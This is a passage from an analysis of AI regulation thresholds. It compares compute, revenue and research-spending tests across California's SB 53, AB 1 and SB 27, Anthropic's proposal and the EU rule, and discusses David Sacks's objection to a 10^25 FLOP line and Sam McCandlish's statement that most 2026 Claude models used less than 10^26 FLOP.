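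Comments on the review collected in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) gave more detail about which companies it would cover. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, agreed with the review that heavy investment in AI research should be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. This test closely resembles the spending condition in Anthropic's framework, and it would close the gap in SB 53 for rich companies with few customers. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, praised the review for "fixing scoping in existing state laws".

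The announcement also promises baseline standards for "all AI developers", which, taken literally, would remove the size threshold for those standards. The phrase is more likely a slogan than a legal definition, because AVERI assumes in its comment that the category of large frontier developers would survive.

The following month Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a different explanation of the Hugging Face episode from KQED's, saying that California's own review had attributed the episode to the state's reliance on the 10^26 line. The recommendations support KQED's explanation more directly, because wider incident reporting addresses the gap that KQED described. The change for companies with large research budgets would not have affected this case, since OpenAI's revenue was already far above $500 million.

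Woodside's comment gives some support to McCandlish's wider point, because it shows that the review found fault with the scope of the state laws as well as with the definition of an incident. The two explanations are compatible, since a law can define both its scope and an incident too narrowly. But if McCandlish meant that the compute line was the main reason for the missing report, his account is hard to reconcile with Snow's testimony.

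Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI praised the review but noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who chooses and pays the independent testers. If a rule uses size as a first filter, the filter is only as useful as the tests that follow it, and a company that picks its own testers could look for the least demanding ones. Anthropic suggests in its framework that highly rated evaluators be assigned at random to reduce this risk.

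### McCandlish's disclosure about Claude

McCandlish, who had co-written the 2020 paper on scaling laws, also said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Claude models were among the most capable in the world that year, so his statement is the best public evidence that the American threshold misses many strong models.

The statement is more credible because it runs partly against Anthropic's interests. It supports the company's case for a lower threshold, but that threshold would also subject more of Anthropic's own models to regulation.

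McCandlish gave no compute totals for individual models, so his statement does not show whether the strongest ones fall below the line. If a company releases ten models in a year and only the three strongest use more than 10^26 FLOP, most of its models are below the line, but the threshold still covers the ones that most need examination. If the three strongest are also below it, the threshold does not serve its main purpose.

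The missing training compute figure matters most for Claude Mythos Preview, whose cyber abilities exceeded the trend in April. If the model used more than 10^26 FLOP, it would be an example of a compute threshold working as intended, but otherwise the clearest recent case of a surprising and dangerous ability would have come from a model outside the legal definition.

He also did not say how Anthropic had counted. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 2 × 10^25 for reasoning training and 3 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data. SB 53 clearly counts the first two, which total 8 × 10^25 and fall below the 10^26 line, but its definition does not mention synthetic data. The European guidelines count all three, and that method puts the model above the line at 1.1 × 10^26.

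A company with a model below the line may still be subject to SB 53 because of another, larger model. The disclosure therefore shows only that many of Anthropic's models did not trigger the duties that apply to a particular release, not that the company was exempt from California's rules.

This gap was partly a political choice. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, excluding foundation models below the compute threshold was one of the changes lawmakers made to the bill to address opponents' concerns.

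### Sacks's objection to 10^25

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, attacked the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. He argued that rules meant for the most advanced AI would therefore reach developers of much weaker systems, and that large companies would gain an advantage because they could absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

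This is a serious objection to a rule based on compute alone. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, which many start-ups could raise, and 10^27 would cost about $700 million. But Anthropic's proposal also includes revenue and spending conditions, which the EconoTimes article does not mention.

The table applies three rules to five invented developers.

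| Developer | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Largest model (FLOP) | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal | EU presumption of systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company with efficient models | $10 billion | $8 billion | 5 × 10^25 | No duties | Covered | Applies |
| Rich new company | $20 million | $1.5 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Lighter duties | Covered | Applies |
| Start-up with one very large model | $20 million | $300 million | 2 × 10^26 | Lighter duties | Not covered | Applies |
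| Start-up with a mid-sized model | $20 million | $60 million | 2 × 10^25 | No duties | Not covered | Applies |
| Start-up with an efficient model | $20 million | $60 million | 3 × 10^24 | No duties | Not covered | Does not apply |

None of the three start-ups would have duties under Anthropic's proposal. Sacks's complaint applies better to the European rule, which uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP regardless of company size.

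A company that only just qualified could probably afford to comply. If the duties cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, or 1% of the research budget for one spending $1 billion. But a company with $480 million in revenue might still delay a product or restructure its business to stay below $500 million.

Start-ups that build on large companies' open models could still suffer indirectly, as critics of SB 1047 had argued. And a bill that copied the 10^25 figure but dropped the money conditions that exempt small developers would have the effect Sacks described.

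The financial conditions in Anthropic's proposal largely determine which companies it covers. At the 2024 price, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would use less than 1% of a $1 billion research budget, so almost any developer that spends that much on building general-purpose models will have trained one above the line. For these companies, the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 mainly affects which models count and whether a company with unusually efficient models is covered at all.

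### What each threshold would catch

Developers rarely publish the total compute used to train their models, so any list of models above each threshold mixes company figures with estimates. The table includes some earlier models for comparison.

| Model or group | Training compute (FLOP) | Kind of figure | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | Calculated from active parameters and tokens | No | No |
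| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Calculated from active parameters and tokens | No | No |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10^25 | Outside estimate | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published by Meta | Yes | No |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10^26 | Company statement without totals | Unknown | No |
| Leading models of 2026 | About 10^27 | Sacks's estimate | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are hard to compare. Sacks's figure may be right for the largest models even if most Claude models used less than a tenth as much compute. But if his figure describes the leading models in general, it fits poorly with McCandlish's statement, because Anthropic was one of the leading developers.

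Kumar and Manning's 2025 forecast gives a rough count of the models covered. By its median figures, lowering the line would raise the total at the end of 2026 from 24 models to 77. About 32 of the 77 would be new that year, compared with 17 of the 24. The forecast assumed that companies would keep concentrating their compute on models near the largest size. McCandlish's statement suggests that at least one leading company did not, so there may be fewer models above 10^26 than forecast.

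The number of covered developers would grow more slowly than the number of covered models, because one company often releases several. Suppose a company has one model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP and four at 5 × 10^25. Lowering the line enough to cover all five would add four models to the regulator's list but no companies.

Whether a threshold of 10^25 operations is too low depends on its purpose. If it is meant to mark a fixed level of capability, the decline in compute needed to reach that level is a reason to lower it. All but the slowest estimates of efficiency gains published since 2024 imply that a model trained with 10^25 operations in December 2026 would be at least as capable as one trained with 10^26 when Biden signed his order.

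If the line should instead mark models close to the largest yet trained, Sacks's figure of 10^27 supports the existing threshold. Heim and Koessler had suggested a tenth of the largest model's compute as a possible relative threshold, and a tenth of 10^27 is 10^26. Sacks did not make this argument, but it is a better defence of 10^26 than the cost to start-ups. Under any relative threshold, though, a few very large training runs would determine the line for everyone.

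A single cut to the threshold would also go out of date as efficiency kept improving. Anthropic's yearly review accounts for this, while changing the number in SB 53 requires a new statute.

### The December bills in California

On 7 December, the first day of California's new legislative session, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a revision of SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, writes that the bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, strengthen enforcement and place independent evaluators inside companies. It would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. The Speaker of the Assembly co-authored the bill, and Attorney General Rob Bonta co-sponsored it.

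Sacks's objection could have more force against AB 1 than against Anthropic's proposal. If AB 1 kept SB 53's lighter duties for every frontier developer, they would apply to a start-up whose final training run cost about $7 million. Those duties are modest, but neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's framework covers such companies.

Senator Josh Becker introduced a more restrictive bill, SB 27, on the same day. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill defines a "very large frontier developer" as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and has at least one model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Revenue is not part of the test. From April 2027, such a developer could devote only a set share of its computing to frontier research and would have to wait a set period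 before using a new model to automate that research.

These limits go well beyond the testing and notification that Heim and Koessler thought a compute threshold could justify. They would apply because of a developer's size, before any test had found a dangerous ability. But SB 27 has a different purpose from a screening rule. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of its sponsors, support the bill because it could slow AI development as a whole. For that purpose, research spending measures almost directly the activity the bill would restrict. The compute condition adds little, since a company with such a budget could cross 10^25 FLOP by spending a small part of it.

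The Great American AI Act, the federal draft released in June, could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements for testing and controlling AI development, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes. No member of Congress had formally introduced the draft when Becker and Bauer-Kahan presented their bills.
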